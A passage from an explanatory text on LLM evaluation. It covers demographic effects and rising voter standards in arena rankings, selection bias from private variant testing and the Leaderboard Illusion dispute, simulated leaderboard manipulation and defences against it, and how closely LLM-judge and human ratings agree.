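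Participants came from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two anonymous models at once. Conversations had to include at least three turns, and the median was six. Participants then chose a winner or declared a tie on five questions: how well the models did the task, how they communicated, how smoothly they adapted, how trustworthy and safe they seemed, and which was better overall.

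The analysis extends the Bradley–Terry model by adding adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics to each chat model's overall score. This lets the researchers estimate, for example, whether young Democrats prefer a model because they are young or because they are Democrats. They then weight the groups to match the US and British populations.

Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons among people aged 18–34, 50% among those aged 35–54 and 40% among older people. If the three groups make up 28%, 32% and 40% of the population, its win rate weighted by population is 48.8%. On a site where 70% of voters are in the youngest group, 20% in the middle group and 10% in the oldest, the same model would win 56% of comparisons.

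Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in HUMAINE, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models by this measure. Many lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart.

Age was the largest source of disagreement. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and second among Britons of the same age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

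Some of this movement must be chance, because models with similar scores easily swap places. But chance affects the comparisons by politics and ethnicity too, so it probably doesn't explain why the differences by age were about twice as large. A company whose customers are mostly retired should therefore be wary of a ranking based on younger people's votes.

Some questions also separated the models better than others. Participants called a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. Detecting a true win rate of 55% requires 780 comparisons that don't end in a tie. At these tie rates, a study would need about 870 comparisons in total for the overall question and 2,230 for trust, ethics and safety.

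The models may have differed in safety despite the high rate of ties. An ordinary conversation about holidays or cooking may never prompt a dangerous response, and a participant may not notice a false claim.

### Voters became harder to please

Voters' standards can also change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They included only dated versions of commercial models, such as the March 2023 GPT-4, and open models with fixed parameters, because these should not have changed during that time. If people judged the same pair of models more harshly in 2024 than in 2023, changes in the models were unlikely to be the cause.

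Fourteen model pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of votes for "both are bad" rose in all 14, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. A regression on all the votes, comparing each pair only with itself, estimated a rise of 1.71 percentage points a month.

Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **Harder prompts:** Adjusting for language, subject and difficulty left a rise of 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts with a single turn, it was 1.30.
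- **Changes in how companies ran the models:** For models whose answers had stayed about the same length, a sign that their settings hadn't changed, the rise was 1.16 points.
- **Changes to the website:** The rise also appeared in the periods between updates to the voting page, at 1.03 to 2.61 points a month depending on which updates they counted.
- **Different voters:** Among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, the rise was 1.90 points. Newcomers were also harsher on their first recorded vote than earlier newcomers had been.

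Seeing a strong model in the previous battle didn't make a voter harsher in the next one. This is consistent with voters' standards rising gradually as they experience better models, including models they use elsewhere, but the researchers couldn't observe that outside use. Voters might also have learned to spot more mistakes without expecting higher quality. The log identifies voters by network address and contains no prompt text, so a shift towards harder questions that the difficulty labels missed could also explain part of the rise.

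The models improved considerably over the same period. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a typical model of August 2024 would have had a win rate of about 78% against one of May 2023. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 19.4% of all battles at the beginning of the period and 20.6% at the end, so this figure alone would not have shown the improvement.

Voters' choices between the two answers were more stable, though the evidence for this comes mainly from 2024. That year, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). The share fell during 2023, but the site had few votes and few models then.

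Arena counts "both are bad" votes as ties, so a rise in those votes can shrink the gap between two models' scores without changing their order. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of the decisive votes and 19% of all votes are ordinary ties. If another 15.5% of votes are "both are bad", the stronger model's win rate is 60.9%, a lead of 77 points. If the "both are bad" share rises to 23.3%, the win rate falls to 59.6% and the lead to 68 points. That 9-point drop is larger than the 7-point gap between the top two models in November 2026.

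### Keeping a fixed reference

An absolute rating is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when people gave it. If a company's customers rated 85% of answers acceptable last year and 80% this year, the model may have gotten worse, or the customers may expect more.

Tracking models that haven't changed can separate these explanations. Of the 18 unchanged models with the most data, 17 showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that change from the model's own results. The average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, so most of the drift was common to all the models and could be removed this way.

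A product team can do something similar by saving a few hundred prompts and answers and mixing them, unlabelled, into each new round of ratings. Suppose raters accepted 80% of the saved answers in January but only 73% of the same answers in July. Their standards have risen, which lowered the acceptance rate by 7 points. If they accept 76% of the current model's answers to the same prompts in July, the current model is 3 points better than the old one, even though 76% is lower than the old model's January rating.

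Saved answers are a stricter reference than an old model that keeps answering new prompts, because the questions also stay the same. They work only if the new raters are similar to the old ones and don't recognise the answers. The team should also keep the unadjusted 76%, because customers who now expect more will be less satisfied even if the model has improved.

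## Spotting selective reporting and manipulation

A published score can also mislead because a company tested many versions of a model and announced only the best result, or because people tried to push the model up a ranking. Knowing roughly how much each practice can change a score makes it easier to judge a suspicious one.

### Choosing the best of many results

Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model in an arena under different code names. Each copy's score has a standard error of 6 points, which takes about 3,300 votes by the rough formula for Arena's margins. Chance will raise some scores and lower others, so if the company publishes only the highest score, that score will be about 9 points too high on average.

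The average excess is the standard error multiplied by a number that depends on how many copies the company tested:

| Identical copies tested | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 |
| Average excess with a standard error of 6 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 13.5 |

A 9-point excess is larger than the gap between the top two models in November 2026. The published confidence interval doesn't account for this excess, because it is usually calculated as if the chosen copy were the only one tested.

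Votes cast after release remove the excess because the copy's earlier luck doesn't carry over to them. If the site discards the old votes, the bias disappears at once, though the score is less certain until enough new votes arrive. If it keeps them, the bias shrinks gradually, with half of the 9.2 points left after 3,300 new votes and a quarter left after 9,900.

In practice, a company's variants differ in quality, so some of the gain is real. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and the measurement error is still 6. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²), or 10 points, and the best of ten will appear about 15 points better than the average variant. About 10 of those points reflect a real difference in voter preference, and new votes will remove only the other 5 or so.

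Selective reporting can inflate scores on any test. With Lambert's standard deviation of 1.48 points between runs of GPQA, the best of five runs would be about 1.7 points too high on average. A company can also choose which category to announce. Comparing two equally good models in 20 independent categories gives a 64% chance that at least one difference will look significant at the 5% level.

### The dispute over private testing

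Arena lets companies test unreleased models under code names, so they can try many variants and pick the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that this and other practices had distorted the ranking. Its data, combined from several sources, cover 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, mostly companies, between January 2024 and April 2025.

Several Cohere employees co-wrote "The Leaderboard Illusion", and Cohere had its own models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The study began after the researchers noticed that one of those models seemed to appear less often than its competitors. Chatbot Arena's organisers also had an interest, since they turned the project into a company the same month the paper came out.

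In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues found 27 private Meta models in the main arena shortly before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 in the arena for images. Google had 10 in the main arena, and academic laboratories had none. The researchers identified the models by asking them who had made them, and the answers are sometimes wrong. They collected battles only from January to March 2025, so other companies may have tested as many variants at other times. The abstract of the later conference version refers only to "one provider" with 27 variants and adds that the model this provider released ranked second.

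*The Leaderboard Illusion* described private testing on LMArena as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected both charges. It pointed to a policy that LMSYS (2024) had published on 1 March 2024, and said any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for. Cohere itself had tested nine private models since January 2025, including image models, which was two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

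Private testing was therefore no secret. But LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that providers could test several variants. If the existing policy didn't make that clear, a small developer could easily have entered one model while a better-informed competitor entered ten.

### How much private testing can raise a score

Singh and colleagues estimated from simulations that testing ten variants would produce a gain of about 100 points, but that testing twenty would produce a gain of only about 50. LMArena objected that these estimates depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrived.

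The calculation for identical copies supports LMArena's figure. With 3,000 votes each, the best of 50 copies would score about 14 points too high if there were no ties, and about 11.5 if 35% of votes were ties. The simulated gains of 50 and 100 points require standard deviations of about 27 and 65 points between variants. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 6 points, so most of the simulated gain must come from real differences in how much voters like the variants.

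As a test, Cohere's researchers also submitted two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B to the live site without telling the organisers this. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the gap was ordinary statistical noise because the confidence intervals overlapped.

That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism. The copies were identical, so the gap between their scores was noise, and a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That 38-point difference is larger than its margin of error of about 34 points, so it was probably not all luck.

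LMArena considered it good for companies to find and release the variant people like best. That may be true for a consumer product if its customers share the voters' tastes. But a company can also choose the variant that best suits the arena, and that variant can differ considerably from the one people can download, as it did with Llama 4 Maverick.

The organisers first responded on Twitter, stressing that they published a score only for the model a company released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, pointed out that this did not address the problem of companies choosing the variant that scored highest. He wanted each leading score to have a footnote giving the number of variants the company had tested and the scores of those it didn't release. Even with only the number of variants, readers could estimate how much of a lead might be luck.

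### Who gets the data

Private tests also give companies data. Each battle supplies a real user's prompt and often a vote, which developers can use to improve their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 8.9% to 41 models they classed as fully open-source.

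LMArena criticised an earlier figure of 8.8% for open-source models because it left out open-weight models such as Llama, and gave 40.9% as the share for all open models. The two open groups in the paper add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, so the disagreement is about which models to call open.

Several practices contributed to the unequal shares. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Some models also appeared far more often than others. Individual models from Google and OpenAI peaked at 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%.

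LMArena said it showed the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable. The policy that LMArena (2025) published in May gave the top ten models a sampling weight of 3 and models still collecting their first 3,000 votes a weight of 5, compared with a standard weight of 1. Appearing more often gives a model's developer more data, though it doesn't by itself raise the model's score.

Recent data is useful partly because visitors repeat one another's questions. Of the single-turn prompts Cohere received through its models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

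To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues tuned the same base model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from the arena. They tested the three models on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge and Llama 3.1 8B as the opponent.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
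| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Going from 23.5% to 49.9% is a relative gain of 112%. LMArena objected that a result on Arena-Hard is not evidence about the live ranking, where people vote. It is right that the 112% figure can't be applied to the live ranking. But Arena-Hard's prompts came from the arena, so the experiment shows that training on arena data can greatly improve results on similar questions.

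Singh and colleagues took the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to the arena. But MMLU barely measures conversational quality, so the model may have become better at chat in general. A chat test with prompts from another source, such as WildBench, would have been a better check.

### Models that stopped appearing

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's public code listed only 47 as retired. The share differed modestly between groups, at 80% of commercial models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones. LMArena's reply didn't dispute the count.

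A retired model's score can become outdated because visitors' prompts change. The share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that was unusually good at Russian but was retired in 2023 had little chance to benefit from this shift.

Removing a model can also affect the scores of the remaining models and distort their ranking. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the mix of tasks changed halfway through. Removing one model at that point produced a different final order from keeping all four. The simulation did not measure how much removals had distorted Arena's ranking.

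### What Arena has changed since

In its reply, LMArena had already promised clearer labels. The table compares the May 2025 policy with the one in force in October 2026.

| | May 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private variants | Several allowed | Several allowed |
| Label on a newly released model's score | "Provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel | "Preliminary" after any anonymous test, until there are enough fresh votes |
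| Votes needed to join the ranking | 3,000, or fewer if the score is precise enough | At least 1,000, typically more |
| Retired models | Public list from June 2025 | Public list |
| Data for outsiders | All votes behind the ranking, from July 2025 | A fraction of the data collected |

The new label is a clear improvement, because under the old rule a company could test ten variants, publish the best and avoid the warning. Arena's changelog dates the change to 18 September 2025. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) records that by April 2026, a company that wanted a score before its model's full release also had to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions were identical. Arena removes the model if they differ.

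Readers can't tell from the label how large the bias might be, because Arena doesn't require companies to disclose how many variants they tested or how the others scored. If ten identical variants each received 1,000 votes with no ties, the best score would be about 17 points too high. "Enough" fresh votes is also vague. Even the earlier threshold of 2,000 would leave 60% of the bias if the site added those votes to 3,000 old ones.

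Arena sometimes restarts a model's vote count. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores in four arenas using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog doesn't give a reason, but restarting the count removes any selection bias from earlier votes.

Singh and colleagues had asked the site to go further by permanently publishing every private variant's score and limiting the number of variants, for example to three per company at a time. With a standard error of 6 points, choosing the best of three identical variants adds about 5 points to the score, compared with 9 for the best of ten. Publishing all the scores would be more useful than a limit because readers could see how unusual the winner was.

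Arena still shares conversations with the companies whose unreleased models it tests, but gives the public only part of the data. Outsiders may find the ranking harder to reproduce than the 2025 promise suggested.

### Deliberate manipulation

Companies that test many variants are following Arena's rules. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026) instead examined what someone willing to cheat could do, using simulations on about 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models. The simulated tactics included dishonest votes, prompts chosen to favour one model, and extra models entered to distort the comparisons. Each could lift a model by up to 15 or 20 places, and combinations could lift one by up to 45.

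The 45-place gain was the largest for any model, and only nine models rose more than ten places in the combined test. Counting places can also exaggerate a change in score. Models just below a cluster of similar scores were the easiest to move up, because a few extra points took them past many others.

The researchers didn't try any of this on the live site, for ethical reasons. The effort needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of votes, so Arena's text ranking, with more than 5 million votes, should be much harder to manipulate than the data they used. Newer rankings and small categories are more vulnerable, and a company's own public voting page is probably more vulnerable still.

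Fleisig and colleagues propose several defences:

- **Against dishonest votes:** Have voters log in and verify their accounts, look for people whose votes consistently help one model, and stop people from viewing many comparisons without voting. Votes spread across a large group would still be hard to detect.
- **Against one-sided prompts:** Group prompts by subject or language and weight the groups evenly, so that a flood of one kind can't dominate the score.
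- **Against distorting entries:** Limit how many similar models anyone can enter at once, and give more weight to wins by strong models. In the simulation, this weighting cut the largest gain from extra entries from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

Weighting prompts by language can keep a change in the mix of votes from changing a model's score. Suppose a model wins 48% of comparisons in English and 70% in a language that normally supplies 2% of votes. Its overall win rate is 48.4%. If that language's share rises to 20% for any reason, the win rate rises to 52.4% although the model hasn't changed. Fixing the language's weight at 2% keeps the win rate at 48.4%. Equal weights would also keep the win rate stable, but they would give the less common language as much influence as English.

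Arena already had some protection. LMArena's 2025 policy lists bot detection, daily limits on votes from one network address, and a delay before publication so staff can correct problems. The site later added its filter for unusual voters, and in January 2026 it began applying its filters for leaked identities and poor data more consistently. The rankings changed very little, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't rule out manipulation that the filters miss.

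### Arena's income and independence

Arena launched a paid service in September 2025. LMArena's *AI Evaluations* describes it as detailed analysis of models' performance for AI laboratories, developers and other businesses, with samples of the underlying feedback and guaranteed delivery times. A laboratory can therefore pay Arena to study its models while competing in Arena's public ranking.

This business's annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so revenue could fall quickly if large ones left. The Next Web doesn't report how much of the revenue comes from laboratories with models in the ranking.

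Investors also expect Arena to grow. In October 2026, it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

LMArena promised to evaluate all models by the same method regardless of commercial interest, to keep the public leaderboard free, and to offer flexible prices to non-profit institutions and developers of open-weight models. None of the evidence here shows that paying customers get higher scores. Laboratories cite LMArena's rankings because people trust them, so it also has a strong reason to protect its reputation.

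A conflict of interest is more likely to affect Arena's rules than its votes. Arena decides how many private variants a company may test, how often models appear and what companies must disclose, and its customers have an interest in all of these. Private testing began well before the paid service, so revenue can't explain why it started. But revenue may make Arena reluctant to impose rules that its customers dislike, such as a requirement that every variant's score be published. Outsiders could judge this better if Arena listed the ranked companies that pay it and released enough data to reproduce the scores.

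### Warning signs in a published score

| Warning sign | What may have happened | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The name in the ranking doesn't exactly match the product | A different version earned the score | The version, date and settings |
| The company tested variants privately and doesn't say how many | It published the luckiest result | The score from votes cast after release |
| The score is "preliminary" or has few votes | It may fall as more votes arrive | The score again a few weeks later |
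| The announcement gives a rank but no margin of error | Chance decided the order | Whether the gap is larger than the combined margin |
| The company names one test or category in which it leads | It chose the best of many results | The overall score and the tests it left out |
| The company compares its own result with a rival's published one | The two used different prompts, settings or numbers of attempts | Scores for both models from one evaluator |
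| The model leads one ranking but does poorly on similar tests | The developer tuned it for that ranking, or its training data contained the questions | New, private prompts |
| A model's rank jumps without a new version | The rules changed, similar models moved slightly, or someone manipulated the votes | The site's record of changes, and the score instead of the rank |
| The organiser earns money from the companies it ranks | Its rules may favour its customers | Who pays, and whether outsiders can reproduce the result |

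## Testing whether the four kinds of evaluation agree

Few teams can afford all four kinds of evaluation, so it helps to know when a cheap one gives the same result as an expensive one. The most direct check is to show the same answers to different judges and compare their verdicts. This includes comparing the rankings those verdicts produce, because judges who often disagree about individual answers can still produce similar rankings.

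### Human raters and GPT-4 on the same answers

In 2023, Hugging Face added ratings by people and by GPT-4 to its Open LLM Leaderboard and checked whether the two matched. Hugging Face's *Can foundation models label data like humans?* describes how a team that included Lambert gave 327 prompts to four open models. The prompts covered brainstorming, creative writing, common sense, question answering and summarizing, and 25 involved code. Each prompt allowed six pairwise comparisons between the four models, for a total of 1,962.

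Raters from Scale AI judged each pair for helpfulness and truthfulness on a scale from 1 (the first answer is much better) to 8 (the second is much better). GPT-4 used the same scale. The team converted both sets of ratings into Elo scores, then ran GPT-4 again in two other ways.

| | Scale AI's raters | GPT-4 | GPT-4, with human-written answers added | GPT-4, also warned about position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
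| Vicuna-13B | 1140 | 1134 | 1148 | 1066 |
| Koala-13B | 1073 | 1082 | 1097 | 1105 |
| OpenAssistant-12B | 986 | 972 | 985 | 1075 |
| Answers written by people | | | 940 | 916 |
| Dolly-12B | 802 | 812 | 824 | 835 |

The first two columns rank the models in the same order, and no model's scores differ by more than 14 points between them. But with only four models, the orders could match by chance. Two random orders of four match one time in 24, and Dolly was so weak that almost any judge would have put it last, which leaves only six possible orders for the other three. The human scores for Vicuna and Koala also had wide, overlapping margins of error.

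On single comparisons, GPT-4 and the raters agreed much less. The correlation between their ratings was 0.60 for brainstorming, 0.55 for creative writing, 0.46 for common sense, 0.44 for question answering, 0.40 for summaries and 0.33 for code. Hugging Face attributes this to people being better at noticing mistakes, which matter more in code than in brainstorming. The figure for code is rough because 25 prompts give only 150 comparisons, so the plausible range is about 0.2 to 0.5. The study doesn't report the correlation between human raters, so inconsistency among them may explain some of the gap between their ratings and GPT-4's.

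GPT-4 ranked answers written by trained people below those of three of the four models. One prompt asked for the genre of *Love in the Time of Cholera*. The person had written "Fiction", while Koala wrote a long paragraph that described the heroine, Fermina Daza, as one of two men in love. GPT-4 gave Koala's answer the strongest possible preference and called it more detailed and accurate.

Half of the human answers were 42 tokens or shorter, which probably counted against them. Hugging Face also suspected that GPT-4 favoured the style of models trained on other language models' output. It published no human ratings of these answers, so people might not have ranked the human answers first either.

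The models' ranking depended on GPT-4's instructions. GPT-4 gave too many 1s, so the team added a warning about this position bias to the prompt. This reversed the bias, and Vicuna fell from first to third. Counting ratings of 4 and 5 as ties put Vicuna first again. Asking GPT-4 to score each answer separately instead reduced the bias considerably and restored the original ranking.

### How rankings can match when single verdicts don't

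A ranking depends on averages, in which random disagreements largely cancel out. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 60% of 327 prompts. A judge also prefers A on 60%, but its choices are independent of theirs. The two agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52% of prompts, barely better than a coin toss. Yet if they repeated the comparison with new prompts, both would put A first more than 999 times in 1,000.

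Adding more prompts doesn't remove a judge's consistent bias. A judge that favours long answers can rank two equally wordy models correctly but will still mark down a terse one. This may be what happened when Hugging Face added the human-written answers. A judge that has agreed with people on one group of models therefore needs another check before it ranks a model with a very different style, such as one tuned to give short answers.

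### What later judges achieve

The judges that Norman and colleagues tested in 2026 agreed with people on MT-Bench hardly any better than the outdated GPT-4 of 2023 did.

Rankings by a newer judge also differ a good deal from the public's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rank 22 models using Arena-Hard's prompts and compared the results with the models' arena scores. On average across the 22 possible comparison models, or anchors, the judge and the voters put about 74% of model pairs in the same order, when chance would give 50%. The figure ranged from 66% to 79% depending on the anchor. The average corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.48, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders.

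DeepSeek-V3 was much more consistent with itself. Its single-anchor rankings had an average tau of 0.90 with its full ranking, which used every possible pair, so they ordered 95% of model pairs the same way. But the anchors that best reproduced the full ranking didn't always come closest to the voters' ranking. With Gemma 3 27B as the anchor, tau was 0.96 with the judge's full ranking and 0.51 with the arena, while with Qwen3 235B it was 0.84 and 0.57. More comparisons by the same judge measure that judge's preferences more precisely, but those preferences may still differ from the public's.

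Figures from 2024 look much closer to agreement. LMSYS reported a Spearman correlation of 0.94 between the first version of Arena-Hard and the arena's English votes across 20 models. Spearman correlations are usually higher than Kendall's tau, but that explains only part of the difference, because a tau of 0.48 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.67.

The choice of models probably explains part of the difference. The 20 models compared in 2024 ranged from GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 82.6% against Arena-Hard's reference model, to Vicuna-33B, which scored 8.6%. The 22 models in the newer study were mostly strong ones from 2024 and 2025. The judges and some of the prompts also differed.

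The choice of judge alone can greatly affect how well automatic scores agree with the arena. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the correlation with the arena fell from 0.94 to 0.77. Claude tended not to rate one answer much better than another and sometimes treated errors in code or mathematics as minor, while GPT-4 Turbo marked them down heavily.

### What a rank correlation leaves out

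In the same study, MT-Bench and length-controlled AlpacaEval both had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the arena, but the latter could confidently separate far more models.

LMSYS therefore also used an agreement score that accounts for margins of error. It covers only pairs of models that the arena can confidently separate. A benchmark gets 1 point if it confidently puts a pair in the same order as the arena, loses 1 if it confidently puts them in the opposite order, and gets 0 if it can't separate them. The average score was 89% for Arena-Hard, 81% for AlpacaEval and 26% for MT-Bench.

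The arena could separate about 163 of the 190 pairs, so MT-Bench's score amounts to about 43 points. MT-Bench separated only about 43 pairs in total, so nearly all of its clear results matched the arena's order.

LMSYS also treated each benchmark as a forecast of the arena's order and calculated its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Arena-Hard scored 0.07, MT-Bench 0.09 and AlpacaEval 0.11. AlpacaEval did worst, although it separated many more pairs of models than MT-Bench, because it more often gave a high probability to the wrong order.

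A random sample of 20,000 arena votes scored 0.08, so Arena-Hard's model judge, costing $25 per model, predicted the full ranking about as well as those votes did. Arena-Hard had an advantage because its prompts came from the arena. The result doesn't show that Arena-Hard would predict the preferences of a company's customers equally well.

### Why agreement falls among the best models

Two evaluations agree more easily when the models differ a lot. Suppose both evaluations measure the same general ability, which varies between models with a standard deviation of *S*. Each also has its own deviations, with a standard deviation of *E*, from chance and from anything that only that evaluation measures. The correlation between their scores is then:

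correlation = *S*² / (*S*² + *E*²)

If *E* is 15 points on Arena's scale and *S* is 100, the correlation is 0.98. If *S* is only 10, the correlation falls to 0.31, even though both evaluations are as accurate as before.

Scores in Arena's text ranking are close together at the top but vary widely across the full list. The top ten models in mid-November 2026 scored between 1501 and 1527, while the list also includes small open models such as IBM's Granite 4.1 8B at 1306 and a version of Mistral Small at 1274.

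Evaluations can agree poorly on which models are best, as they did in November 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first, with 65 points. IT之家 lists the model seventh in the text ranking for 16–22 November.

The table compares five leading models that have scores on both lists, ranked only against one another.

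| Model | Index | Arena text | Difference in rank | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 (1st) | 1503 (5th) | 4 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 (2nd) | 1513 (3rd) | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 (3rd) | 1527 (1st) | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 (4th) | 1506 (4th) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 (5th) | 1520 (2nd) | 3 | 9 |

The squared rank differences add up to 30, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × 30 / (5 × 24), or −0.5. With five models, random orders give −0.5 or lower more than one time in five, so this result doesn't show that voters dislike capable models.

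Two weaker models, Kimi K3.1 Pro (46 on the index) and GLM-5.3 (32), come last in that order on both lists. If they are added, the squared rank differences still add up to 30, but with seven models the correlation is 1 − 180 / 336, or 0.46. Five more models at the bottom, in the same order on both lists, would raise it to 0.90, even though the rankings of the top five would be unchanged.

The index scores are from slightly different dates. The scores for Neon and Carbon come from *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* by Artificial Analysis (2026), published on 18 November. Those for Argon, Kimi and GLM come from the launch of the index's current version in late October (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Argon is 9 points behind Opus 5.5, so small updates since then are unlikely to have changed the order.

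### Why Fable 5.2 was first on one list and seventh on the other

**Chance** is the easiest explanation to check. Fable 5.2's text score was 1503 ±9, from 5,216 votes. It was 10 points behind Neon, which is less than their combined margin of about 13, so Fable 5.2 could belong in third place. Arena (2026) listed Fable 5.2 eighth, at 1502, in a snapshot dated 22 November.

But Fable 5.2 trailed Carbon by 24 points, with a margin of error of 13, and Argon by 17, with a margin of error of 10. Chance therefore doesn't explain either gap, and IT之家 reports unchanged scores for Carbon and Argon a week later. The preference was slight, since a 24-point lead gives Carbon an expected win rate of only 53% against Fable 5.2.

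Chance affects the index too. One of its science tests has 40 questions and counts for a tenth of the total, so each question is worth a quarter of a point. Fable 5.2's lead of about 3 points over second-place GPT-6.2 Astra is less secure than its 15-point lead over Argon.

**Settings** can change a score substantially. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort. Fable 5.2 ran at maximum effort for both lists, so a change in its settings can't explain its drop, but different settings may have affected its rivals. Opus 5.5, for example, ran at maximum effort for the index and at high effort in the arena. The reported settings also need checking, because IT之家 gives Neon's setting as "High" while Arena's snapshot from the same week has "xHigh".

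The handling of refusals is another setting to check. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a report on the earlier Fable 5, explains that the model's safeguards blocked some test questions. Evaluators could count these as failures or pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis passed them to the weaker model, on roughly 8% of tasks. It also ran Fable 5.2 with a fallback model. If the share was still 8% and the fallback model solved half of those tasks, counting them as failures would have lowered Fable 5.2's score by about 4 points, which is its whole lead over Neon. An evaluator can rule out the effect of settings by running every model at the same effort and reporting the score with and without the fallback.

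**Different tasks** probably matter most here. An evaluator can test this by keeping the kind of judge the same and changing the tasks. Fable 5.2 led Arena's front-end and agent rankings that same week, so visitors can evidently see its strengths when the work is long or technical.

Everyday questions may not be hard enough to show differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had the same Arena text score as Fable 5.2, with a margin of error of only 3 points. If easy prompts explain the tie, Fable 5.2 should rank higher in Arena's "hard" and "expert" categories than in the overall list.

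Test-based rankings also have different leaders. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and trading. Even within Artificial Analysis's index, the lead on the nine tests was split among six models in late October. Kimi K3.1 Pro led one of the coding tests despite trailing the overall leader by 12 points.

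The effects of **style and the judge** are harder to separate from the effect of the task. Separating them requires different judges to evaluate the same task, and coding comes close to this. Neon scored 59 and Fable 5.2 scored 58 on Artificial Analysis's coding tests, while Arena's front-end voters preferred Fable 5.2 by 59 points, an expected win rate of 58%. But building a web page is different from fixing a large program, and the coding tests ran each model inside its own company's software. Human graders also don't always prefer Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that they rated GPT-6.2 Astra above it, 1318 to 1271, when comparing interactive 3D scenes.

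A reader can compare Fable 5.2's text ranking with style control on and off. A large change would suggest that length or formatting affects its ranking, though tone could still matter. Waiting time could also have an effect, because Artificial Analysis measured nearly four minutes before Fable 5.2 began its answer at maximum effort. If visitors are impatient, Fable 5.2 should do better in battles where both models are equally slow.

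A team that needs a firmer answer can collect a few hundred of its own prompts, run the models on them at fixed settings, and have both experts and ordinary users judge the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the experts prefer Fable 5.2 and the users don't, the difference comes from the judges. If both groups prefer it on hard prompts and neither does on easy ones, the difference comes from the tasks.

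Checking only whether two lists have the same leader is a weak test of whether they agree. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) announced on 28 October that Carbon led the index. Arena's November ranking also put Carbon first, so the two lists would pass this test however they ordered the other models.

### Which kinds agree, and how closely

The figures below come from different models, years and measures, so a higher number in one row doesn't necessarily mean closer agreement than in another. None of these comparisons covers all four kinds of evaluation on the same models.

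| Source | What it compares | Models | Agreement on the ranking | Agreement on single verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
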